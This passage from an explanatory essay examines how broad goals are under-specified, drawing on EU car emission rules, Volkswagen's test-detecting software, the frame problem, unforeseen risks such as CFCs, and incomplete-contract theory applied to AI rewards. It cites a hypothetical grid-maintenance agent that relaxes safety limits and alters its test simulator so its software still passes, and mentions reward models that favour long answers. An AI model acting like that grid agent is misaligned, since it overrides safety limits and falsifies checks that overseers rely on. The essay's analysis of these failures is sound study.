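where M is the average mass of a manufacturer's new cars in kilograms. A company that made its cars 100 kg lighter therefore got a limit about 4.6 grams tighter. An extra 100 kg adds roughly 7.5 to 12.5 grams per kilometre, according to an estimate cited by Helmers, Leitão and colleagues (2019), in *CO2-equivalent emissions from European passenger vehicles in the years 1995–2015*. Lighter cars still helped a company meet its target, but the formula took back somewhere between a third and three-fifths of the benefit. In practice cars got heavier. The European Court of Auditors calculated that average mass grew by about 10% and engine power by 25% between 2011 and 2022, which cancelled out the improvements in engine technology.

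Manufacturers also sold more diesel cars, which burn less fuel per kilometre than similar petrol cars. Silicon Republic reported that the EU's environment agency named diesel sales as one of the main reasons for the early success. Diesel's share of the European car fleet rose from 11% in 1990 to 41% in 2014. Helmers and colleagues modelled the warming effect of all European cars from 1995 to 2015, with and without the diesel boom, and found that the two totals differed by only 0.4%.

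One reason is that diesel cars without filters emit soot, which also warms the climate. Drivers who switched to diesel also tended to buy bigger cars and drive further, since the fuel cost them less. The 0.4% is imprecise because estimates of how strongly soot warms the climate vary widely. Most of the boom came before the 2009 target, under low diesel taxes and a voluntary target, so the 2009 target was not its main cause. Still, favouring diesel seems to have done almost nothing for the climate. Diesel cars also emitted up to 15 times as much nitrogen oxide (NOx) per kilogram of fuel as petrol cars. NOx damages lungs, but a carbon dioxide target doesn't cover it.

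The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) used data from about 8 million of these meters to estimate what happened after these changes.

| New cars in the EU | Change in official emissions | Change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All cars, 2009–2019 | −16% | less than −7% |
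| All cars, 2018–2023 | −28% | −15% |
| Without zero-emission cars, 2018–2023 | −16% | −1% |

The first row comes from the European Court of Auditors and the others from Díaz and colleagues. The 15% fall is a real success for the policy, and it came from battery-electric cars, which have no exhaust emissions in the laboratory or on the road.

Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, show the widest gap between official and actual emissions. Regulators calculated the official figures by assuming that people would mostly drive these cars on electricity. But many drivers have company cars and don't pay for petrol, so they save nothing by plugging in. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure. Those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre against an official 24, according to an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment,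 reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

The EU corrected its assumption in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027, which carmakers want cancelled. A draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending further corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). Regulators can therefore know how a measure fails and still struggle to change it, because companies have built their plans around it.

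### Software that recognised the test

Most of the methods that lowered official carbon dioxide figures were legal, but Volkswagen committed fraud to pass a different test, for NOx. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began to design a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 and concluded that they could not make one that both met the new NOx limit and attracted enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the official test by its published pattern of speeds. The car ran its emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

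Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much strain on the exhaust system, so they improved the software's ability to detect tests so that the cars would spend less time with their emissions controls fully on. The company told regulators and customers that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between the cars' test and road emissions by taking measurements on the road.

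More than a decade later, courts still disagree about what such rules prohibit. In July 2026 England's High Court (2026) ruled on claims by about 1.6 million people against several other diesel manufacturers. According to Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026), a summary by a set of barristers, the judge held that a prohibited "defeat device" must detect the official test and serve to make the emission controls work better during it. Controls that only work less well in ordinary driving don't meet that definition. Three of 20 sample vehicles had prohibited devices. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, said British law now differs from the law in much of Europe. A manufacturer could therefore sell the same car lawfully in one country and unlawfully in another.

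### "Collision avoidance"

Self-driving cars add the problem of specifying how to drive. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that if you ask people what they want from a self-driving car, they will say "collision avoidance". But a car that stays parked satisfies that goal alone best. Cars that put safety above everything else go too slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick. Sadigh often got stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for things like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

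Her examples date from around 2020, and self-driving taxis have improved a lot since. Their engineers had to find out what else people wanted. Anca Dragan, who spent one day a week at the self-driving company Waymo for six years, lists some of the questions in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). They include how to define passengers' comfort, how to drive without alarming people, and when a car may cross a double line. Crossing one is illegal in California, but sometimes everyone wants the car to do it, for instance to get past a broken-down lorry. Passengers recognise most of these preferences when a car violates them, even if they would never have thought to list them, so test drives are a good way to discover what a goal left out.

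### Buying what one cannot judge

Test drives help less when the buyer doesn't understand the work well enough to notice what is wrong. Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI* that the client's ignorance is usually the main obstacle to outsourcing intellectual work. He is mainly concerned with the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but he means the argument to apply more generally.

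Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. A dishonest expert could give her something that only looks right to her. An honest one might misunderstand what she needs without either of them realising. She may also hire the wrong person. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who blamed ugly American cars on executives who lacked the taste to recognise a good designer. Worst of all, a client who can't tell that the work has failed has no reason to try again. Wentworth's remedy is for her to learn more about the subject, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps.

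The obvious reply is that people buy cars without knowing how to make one. A reviewer of the essay points out that it is easier to understand an idea than to come up with it, so a client can often check work she could not have done. Car buyers don't need to check most of the manufacturer's work themselves, because they can rely on official tests, warranties and the manufacturer's reputation.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to explain why such protections matter. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will offer about $7,000, so the owners of good cars won't sell, and mostly bad ones remain for sale. A warranty can fix this. If a good car needs $300 of repairs in its first year and a bad one needs $3,000, a promise to pay for repairs is cheap only for someone selling a good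 car.

Volkswagen's American customers had all three protections. Their cars had passed an official test and came with a warranty from a famous company, but the buyers still didn't know about the NOx. A warranty helps only if the owner notices a fault, and NOx does most of its harm to other people. The researchers who discovered the problem understood emissions and had the equipment to measure them. Buyers can do without expertise as long as independent experts can judge the product and have a reason to look. That is usually true of cars, which experts have been testing for over a century. Wentworth's argument is much stronger when an AI system produces something new that no outside expert yet knows how to test.

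### Comparison with climate change

Instructions to build cars and to solve climate change both leave out the effects on people who have no say, such as those living beside a busy road or in a country whose rainfall might shift. Both also tend to rely on measures that companies can meet without achieving the purpose, as the HFC-23 plants did with carbon credits.

Building a car differs from solving climate change mainly in that somebody usually has the missing knowledge. A chemist knows how long the coating will last, and an assembler knows when a part doesn't feel right. An AI system could recover much of what the buyer left out by asking such people or buying from their employers. It couldn't do this for the parts of a climate goal that people haven't decided yet, such as whether to reflect sunlight.

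Carmakers can also learn from mistakes more easily. They crash prototypes on purpose and recall faulty cars, but there is no second Earth on which to test a climate policy. This advantage shrinks as the number of cars grows. By 2014 the EU had about 104 million diesel cars. Governments have stopped encouraging people to buy them, but many will stay in use for years afterward.

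## Why the missing parts cannot all be listed in advance

Climate policy and car manufacturing both fit a general argument about what happens when someone gives a broad goal to a capable AI system:

1. The principal cannot list every step the goal needs.
2. So she has to state the goal as an outcome and leave the steps to the system.
3. She cannot list every effect she would reject.
4. A strong search for the outcome will use steps that affect things she did not list.
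5. Nothing else reliably fills the gap.

If all five premises are true, the system will sooner or later do something that the principal would have forbidden if she had thought of it. The first three premises need an argument, even though they can seem to say only that people cannot think of everything, because the second doesn't strictly follow from the first and the third is easy to overstate.

### Obstacles nobody can foresee

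Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that people can only specify the outcomes of large, novel projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. Someone who asks for a cake without giving a recipe names the result and leaves the cook to work out the steps. A request for a cancer cure has to work the same way, because nobody knows the steps.

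Nobody can list all the steps in advance because the later ones depend on what the earlier ones reveal. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells carry electrical signals by putting electrodes inside the unusually thick nerve fibres of squid. A patron who wanted to understand nerves could have asked for that result, but she probably would not have known to specify squid.

Barnett and Gillen add that planning for every obstacle would take far more work than dealing with obstacles as they arise. Suppose a project has 20 stages, any one of ten obstacles can arise at each stage, and the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. A complete plan would need more than 10²⁰ entries, while a system that waits to see what comes up has to solve only 20 problems.

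*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar point about rewards. A designer can reward an AI system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. She could instead reward the system for acting as human experts do, but no expert has found a cure that the system could copy.

A principal can state a goal as an outcome and still add limits. Winning at chess, for example, means reaching checkmate using only legal moves. Barnett and Gillen's sample definition of a cancer cure asks for a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves "the patient otherwise unharmed". That phrase has to cover every way a drug might harm a human body. It also protects only the patient, not the people on whom researchers tested earlier versions.

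### Approving the steps as they come

A person who cannot list the steps toward a goal in advance may still be able to judge each one when it comes up. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research group that worked on AI tools for reviewing scientific papers, recommends supervising how a system works instead of rewarding its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood each part and the plan for deploying it, although they had no results from a similar telescope.

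To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, for instance, a system might define the question, search for studies, discard the badly designed ones and combine the rest. A person could check each step. The system could even divide up the task as it went along, because a person could check each proposed division too. The principal would then never need a complete list of steps, and she wouldn't have to specify only the outcome she wants.

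Checking takes time, though. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI assistant that does four hours' worth of research per request and makes a scientist 30 times as productive. If the scientist works 12 hours a day, the assistant has to deliver 12 × 30 = 360 hours' worth of work a day, which takes 90 requests. That leaves her eight minutes to understand each result and set the next task. Some work, such as a proof that takes 12 hours to find, also makes little sense until it is finished.

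The limit of eight minutes per request comes from the thirtyfold speed-up, which is a very demanding target. A scientist aiming to work only three times as fast would need nine requests a day and could spend 80 minutes on each.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* raises a different difficulty, using the example of a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to measure distance. The essay considers a system that learns only from a person's opinion of each proposed step, before anyone carries it out. According to the essay, such a system would be safer in one way, because it would not learn from experience that gaining money or influence is useful, but it would probably be much less capable. Judging a step late in the project may require so much background that the checker would almost have to redo the project herself.

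Ought disagrees about how much ability would be lost, but acknowledges that developers can nearly always improve a system on any single measure by training it directly on results. Competition therefore pushes them to train that way. So the second premise is a claim about a trade-off. People can keep control of the steps if they accept slower work or a less capable system. That may well be worthwhile for moving a customer database, but it would be much harder to persuade people to wait longer for a cancer cure.

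Approving each step also helps only if the person who checks it can recognise a bad effect in advance.

### The telephone, the potato and the bomb

In the 1960s, programmers were already struggling to list the effects of actions. To get a machine to plan, they described the world in sentences of logic, including what each action requires and what it changes. The program then deduced which actions would reach the goal.

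In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes used this method to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by telephone. They had to add the assumption that a man who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts, a programmer might need *n* × *m* such statements, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. Nearly all of them would be about facts that an action doesn't change. The need for so many statements became known as the frame problem, and researchers soon identified two related problems.

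| Problem | What the programmer cannot finish listing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | What an action leaves unchanged | Looking up a number doesn't make the telephone disappear. |
| Qualification | What has to be true for an action to work | Turning the key starts the car, unless there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. |
| Ramification | What an action changes indirectly | Pulling a wagon out of a room also moves the bomb on the wagon. |

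Any step can fail for a reason nobody wrote down. This is called the qualification problem, and it supports the premise that nobody can list every step. The ramification problem supports a second premise, that nobody can list all the effects.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) tells a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. When its bomb explodes, it is still working through them and has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

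Logicians have largely solved the frame problem in its original form. In Raymond Reiter's method (1991), the programmer lists the actions that can change each fact, and the program assumes that nothing else changes it. This works well in a small, known setting such as a simulated warehouse, but badly when the programmer doesn't know everything that can change a fact.

Language models avoid much of the difficulty because they learn from text instead of from lists. Any current model can predict that a bomb on a wagon will move with the wagon, and it may predict many side effects that its user would miss. But these three problems concern what will happen, and even a perfect forecast would not identify which effects the system's principal would reject.

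### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Standard decision theory starts from a complete list of possible acts and of states the world might be in. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage imagines a person who judges how likely each state is and how much she values the outcome of each act in each state. She then picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together.

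Savage knew that nobody could do this for a whole life, and called the idea "utterly ridiculous". He applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified pictures of a decision that leave nearly everything out. In his best-known example, a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl considers whether the sixth is rotten, but not whether the bowl is poisonous. Savage thought choosing a suitable small world was a matter of judgement and experience, and his theory includes no way to tell when someone has chosen badly.

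The history of refrigerators shows how badly this can turn out. In the 1920s, many refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases. In 1928, Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, looked for a safer gas and chose a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), which was neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

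Suppose a careful engineer had assessed the new gas in 1930. The numbers here are invented.

| Worst effect of the gas | Her probabilities in 1930 | After she learns of the ozone risk |
|---|---|---|
| It poisons somebody | 2% | 1% |
| It starts a fire | 1% | 0.5% |
| It damages the ozone layer | Not on the list | 50% |
| It does no serious harm | 97% | 48.5% |

Her probabilities in 1930 already add up to 100%, which leaves none for damage to the ozone layer. She left this danger out because she had never thought of it, whereas a zero would mean that she had considered it and dismissed it. Until she thinks of it, she cannot estimate its probability, look for evidence, ask an expert about it or tell anyone to avoid it.

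The last column follows a rule from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013). When a person rules out a possibility, ordinary Bayesian reasoning scales up the remaining ones in proportion. Karni and Vierø propose the reverse for discoveries, scaling down the old possibilities to make room for the new one. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives this "reverse Bayesianism" as a formula:

P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

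where E and F are any two old possibilities, P₀ is a probability before the discovery and P₁ is one after it. Poisoning was twice as likely as fire before the engineer heard about ozone, and it still is. The rule doesn't supply the 50%, which has to come from chemistry.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue that even the ratios can change. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning his surprise birthday party, which had never occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely relative to their just being good friends, although he had already considered both possibilities.

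Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, also reject fixed ratios, arguing that telling someone about a possibility can give her information as well as make her aware of it. The general rule in *Unforeseen Evidence* allows for this by keeping the ratios fixed only when she learns nothing else from the discovery. These disagreements are about what to believe after a discovery, so none of the rules could have helped the engineer in 1930.

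She could have added a row for "something I haven't thought of". *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who know that their lists may be incomplete. People can sometimes estimate how likely a surprise is. If a biologist catches 1,000 beetles and 30 species turn up exactly once, the chance that the next beetle belongs to a species not yet caught is about 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%, according to a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

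But this doesn't tell the biologist whether the new species will eat her crops. A principal has the same problem, because her calculation needs a value as well as a probability for each outcome, and she can't say how bad an unknown effect would be. She can still be cautious in general ways, such as keeping backups or starting small. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn to recognise situations in which surprises are likely. Surprises are likely when a company puts a new chemical into millions of homes, but not when it opens its fifth identical warehouse.

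### Running out of time

Lack of time, as well as unawareness, can keep people from listing every unwanted effect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that a designer could write down her preferences exactly if she had enough time. She doesn't, and the paper calls her resulting doubt about what to write "specification uncertainty". This assumption is generous to people who set broad goals, but even if it holds, they may not have time to write a complete list.

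In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on there being few power cuts and on the software passing regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to prevent damage when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits, which reduces power cuts, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Engineers could forbid both tricks afterwards, but the researchers think there are too many possible failures to exclude beforehand.

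### A short rule instead of a long list

The engineer in 1930 might not have needed to know about ozone to forbid damaging it. A rule such as "don't give anyone cancer" covers the ozone layer without mentioning it, since damaging the layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Similarly, Barnett and Gillen point out that murder law depends on the result, the intention and the cause of a death, so it covers methods that nobody had invented when legislators wrote it.

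This is a good objection to any claim that a principal must name each unwanted effect separately. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends the idea with a general definition of harm. An event is harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some normal level and a different event would have led to a better one. Under this definition, a robot that clouds crystal glasses in a dishwasher causes harm even if nobody mentioned dishwashers, as long as the glasses would normally stay clear and washing them by hand would have kept them clear.

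The definition still needs a value for each outcome and a model of what causes what. If the model doesn't connect heat with cloudy crystal, it won't count the dishwasher as harmful, just as a causal model from 1930 wouldn't have counted CFCs in refrigerators as harmful. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes algorithms that compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, but acknowledges that they remain vulnerable to errors in their models. A general rule can replace a very long list, but someone or something must still recognise the cases it covers. The rule also doesn't settle how to choose between two harms, as when a climate plan and further warming both threaten food supplies.

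### A claimed proof that harm cannot be specified

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims that no specification of harm can be complete, however general it is and however much data goes into it. He first considers three simpler approaches. A list of harmful situations fails because chemotherapy can be right for one patient and wrong for another. Predicting harm fails because some harm becomes apparent only years later. Checking a system against a set of formal rules fails if nobody thought to include a type of harm, such as emotional harm.

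His main argument uses information theory. Let O be the true answer to whether each case is harmful, and let S be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is for a case picked at random. It is one bit if half the cases are harmful. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. A specification that settles every case correctly removes all of it, so I(O; S) = H(O). Young's theorem holds that if O is external to the specification, then

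I(O; S) < H(O)

In his proof sketch, O is external, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would contain all the information in O, so no specification is complete.

The first step assumes the conclusion. "External" normally means that something other than the specification determines the answer, which doesn't imply that the specification is missing any information. Suppose a building's owner decides that a cleaning robot must stay out of three of its eight rooms, and the programmer copies her list correctly. The owner's decision is external to the program. For a room picked at random, the uncertainty H(O) about whether the robot may enter is about 0.95 bits, and the program removes all of it. If "external" instead means "not fully contained in the specification", the theorem is true by definition and applies only to specifications already assumed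 to be incomplete.

Young also argues that words such as "harm" have several meanings, and he measures this with what he calls semantic entropy. If half of all people count only physical injury as harm and the other half also count distress, the semantic entropy is one bit. He conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. In support, he argues that H(O) is then above zero too, and infers from this that there is a gap. But H(O) is also above zero for the eight rooms, where there is no gap.

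He suggests estimating the entropy H(O) from how much people disagree about which cases are harmful, but disagreement doesn't measure entropy. If everyone agrees on which 500 of 1,000 cases are harmful, the entropy is still one bit.

The paper's most convincing part is an example from emergency medicine, where a system told to minimise harm must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. The example shows that some questions about harm are undecided. This is a real obstacle, but we don't need a theorem to see it. Young's practical advice to build systems that recognise doubtful cases and handle them cautiously doesn't need a theorem either.

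### When an incomplete instruction is good enough

Even a valid proof of Young's theorem would show little about how dangerous a specification is, because his inequality would hold both for a specification that is wrong about one trivial case in a billion and for one that allows mass poisoning.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe. Their test is whether a plan that scores highest under the specification could be one the principal would reject. Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer records by Friday as cheaply as possible, and forgets to mention privacy.

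| Plan | Cost | Would the company accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a conversion program in-house | $400 | Yes |
| Pay a specialist firm | $3,000 | Yes |
| Use a free website that keeps copies of the records | $0 | No |

The free website is cheapest, so the instruction fails the test. If the company's network blocked outside websites, the in-house program would be the cheapest remaining plan, and the same instruction would pass even though the company still hasn't said anything about privacy.

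The test is sound, but applying it requires knowing which plans are possible and which of them the principal would accept. An IT manager might be able to work that out for a database in an afternoon, but nobody could do it for "solve climate change". The test can therefore show that a narrow instruction is safe more easily than it can show that a broad one is.

The same instruction can also produce different results as AI systems and the world change. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a more capable system may find ways to exploit an inadequate goal that a weaker one would miss. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that AI systems also change the world the instruction was written for. A rule that a system must be transparent might originally have meant that it should explain its decisions clearly. Once a system can produce clear, convincing explanations that have little to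 do with how it reached a decision, it is no longer clear from the rule which kind of transparency people wanted. Spizzirri objects to specifications that nobody revises, though he thinks fixed ones are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision.

People also get good results from instructions with large gaps. Businesses often sign what economists call incomplete contracts, which don't say what to do in every situation, and few of these end in disaster. A contractor usually has only so many ways to do the job, and both sides know roughly which ones the client would hate.

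## How people delegate work they cannot fully describe

People's success with incomplete contracts, in business and elsewhere, is a strong objection to the idea that broad goals are dangerous. A government can tell its health ministry to shorten waiting lists, or a couple can ask a builder for a nicer kitchen, and the results are usually acceptable.

Companies even do business without settling the terms. Stewart Macaulay (1963), in *Non-contractual Relations in Business*, describes a packaging manufacturer that sampled its orders from four years in the 1950s. In each sample, roughly 60 to 75% of the orders had no agreed terms or no binding contract. Macaulay found that business people usually settled their disputes without going to court.

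The objection applies to AI only if the conditions that make human delegation work also hold when people delegate to an AI system. Economists and lawyers have spent decades working out what those conditions are.

### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example of a contract that only looks complete. A farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, and a buyer agrees to pay $200. Neither means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

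Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the event, and others because covering it would cost too much. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to write a clause about an event that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the client $10,000. The clause would save the client at most $100 on average (1% × $10,000), so she is better off without it.

A clause is also of little use if a court can't check the facts. The couple and their builder may both know that he was careless, but the couple could struggle to prove it to a judge. People sometimes leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or one side may keep quiet about a risk because mentioning it would weaken its bargaining position.

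### What fills the gaps

Courts read unwritten terms into agreements. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant whose employer tells her to send a document by overnight mail. He hasn't named a courier, but American law gives her implied authority to do what she reasonably understands the task to require. If he allows her $100 and wants the document there by 10 a.m., she can probably choose a $95 courier over a $75 one that has been unreliable lately. If she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

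Someone who acts on another person's behalf also owes that person a duty of loyalty. If a client sends his agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and she finds them for $9,000, she can't keep the difference, even though he never told her not to. Doctors and lawyers have similar professional duties. Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that broad legal standards like these help people apply shared expectations to situations that nobody specified.

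When no such duty settles a question, somebody still has to decide. The economist Oliver Hart calls the right to make that decision a residual control right. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), he imagines a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash in the coal is hurting the plant's profits, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner has the right to choose which coal to dig, so he can supply the ashy kind.

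When a plant's contract with a coal mine doesn't cover ash, the two sides can renegotiate, but the mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal because the plant has no cheap alternative. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The plant could avoid it by buying the mine in advance, which would give it the right to decide about ash and anything else the contract left out. But the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for better ways to run it, since the plant could take most of the gains.

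Concern for their reputation also leads people to do things a contract leaves out. A builder who wants more work will fix a crooked cupboard door whether or not the contract covers doors, as long as future customers are likely to hear about it.

These protections don't always work, even between people. Hart describes American contracts with private prison companies that cover food, hygiene, health care and much else, but leave large gaps about the use of force and the quality of guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent than public ones, although comparing them is difficult because they may hold different kinds of prisoners. He thinks private companies are well suited to collecting rubbish but not to running maximum-security prisons. Competition can discipline a bad school or hospital because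 people can go elsewhere, which prisoners can't do.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

People who can't fully describe the work they delegate might offer a larger reward for good results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when only part of the work can be measured, this can lead workers to neglect the rest. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

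The kitchen example illustrates the result, using invented numbers. Suppose the builder will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides his time. He spends *c* hours on careful workmanship, which the couple can't measure, and *s* hours on keeping to the schedule, which they can. A week's work is worth 10 × *c* × *s* dollars to them, so they need both.

| How they pay him | Hours on care | Hours on schedule | Value of the week's work |
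|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | 10 × 20 × 20 = $4,000 |
| Fixed wage plus a bonus for speed | 0 | 45 | 10 × 0 × 45 = $0 |

The bonus makes him work longer and ruins the kitchen. Even a tiny bonus would have this effect in the model, because an hour of care tires him as much as an hour of rushing and earns him nothing extra. The couple do best by paying no bonus, even though they could measure his speed perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can better specify and check quality.

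Real builders take some pride in their work, so the effect is usually milder. The effect also depends on the two tasks competing. If teaching grammar makes it easier to teach essay writing, rewarding grammar can improve both. When tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable ones to one worker and the rest to another.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to self-driving cars. Designers can fairly easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. They may therefore need to weaken the reward for speed. If courtesy adds nothing to the score, training will favour giving up any amount of it for a slightly faster trip, even though software doesn't get tired as a builder does.

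### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argue that designing a reward for an AI system is much like writing a contract. The designer can't think of everything, and covering more cases takes more engineering. She may not know how to turn some of her aims into a reward, just as the parties to a contract can't rely on facts that a court can't verify. They conclude that mistakes in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

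Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract also mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase. If each box earns $1 and the detour reduces the day's total from 100 boxes to 90, the robot compares $100 with $90 and goes straight ahead. The person also expects to lose, say, $200 if she breaks the vase, so she compares −$100 with $90 and takes the detour. The $200 might represent the price of a new vase, a lost job or shame.

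Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the person's contract includes these penalties even though nobody wrote them down, because she lives in a community with courts, customs and gossip. No such community adds unwritten penalties to the robot's reward.

A rule never to break a vase wouldn't be enough for a robot that carries boxes. The boxes might contain medical supplies that injured people need urgently, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the injured people might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. One proposal is therefore for AI systems to predict what the people around them would consider wrong, and to count that against an action. This differs from learning one user's preferences, because norms belong to a group.

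One proposal is to give an AI system the equivalent of an ownership stake. For a program that labels photographs on a social network, part of the reward could depend on the success of the whole network, including its advertising income and press coverage. An offensive label would then lower the program's reward even if no designer had thought to forbid it. But the network's success is itself a proxy, and a network can prosper while harming people who never use it.

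### Applying the idea to language models

In 2018, few AI systems had any information about vases beyond what their designers had given them. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models, which have learned a great deal about human customs from text but are still trained with an incomplete reward.

Developers often build that reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. They give each answer a score *r* and assume that the probability of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

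P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Developers adjust the scoring of answers until it fits the choices people made between them. If one answer scores one point more than another, people should choose it about 73% of the time. The developers then train the model to produce answers with high scores. The scores are least reliable for situations unlike any that people judged. They can also reward the wrong feature of an answer, such as length, so a model may learn to write long answers even when the extra words don't help anyone.

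Stanczak and colleagues draw on social norms, economics and law for ways to fill such gaps. A model that followed local norms would not suggest an evening at a bar to someone in a place that bans alcohol. Norms also change, so a model trained mainly on text written before the pandemic might treat working from home as unprofessional. They take from economics the idea of rewards that depend on how well a model serves different groups, so that developers can't raise the reward just by pleasing the majority.

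Their comparison is a little strained in places. They say a user proposes a contract whenever she types a prompt, but she offers the model no reward, and the developer set the rewards earlier. They also admit that calling the problem an incomplete contract can make it sound as if a few known parties only have to finish their agreement. They would rather let the public help decide what models should aim for.

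*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system could fill a gap in its instructions by working out what the people affected would have agreed to. In one version, the system multiplies each person's gains, compared with having no agreement, and picks the option with the highest product. Suppose an agent moving customer records has to choose when to take the website offline. One time would gain the sales team 8 points and the support team 1, while another would gain each team 4. The agent chooses the second time because its product is higher (16 against 8), even though its total is lower (8 against 9).

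Levine and colleagues would also subtract the time and computing power needed to simulate an agreement. An agent could follow a ready-made rule for a small matter and bring people together to negotiate over a new and important one. This seems sensible for an office but helps much less with climate change, because the method looks for agreements that leave everyone better off than having no agreement. Nearly any climate plan would leave somebody worse off, and the agent would have to guess how billions of people value what they might gain or lose.

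### What human delegates have that AI systems lack

The difference in shared background was the largest in 2018, and it has narrowed the most. A current language model can infer that people don't want broken vases, but its inferences about what a request leaves out can still be wrong in unusual circumstances. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, and point out that it is hard to know how much to pay for a staple food when bird flu has raised its price.

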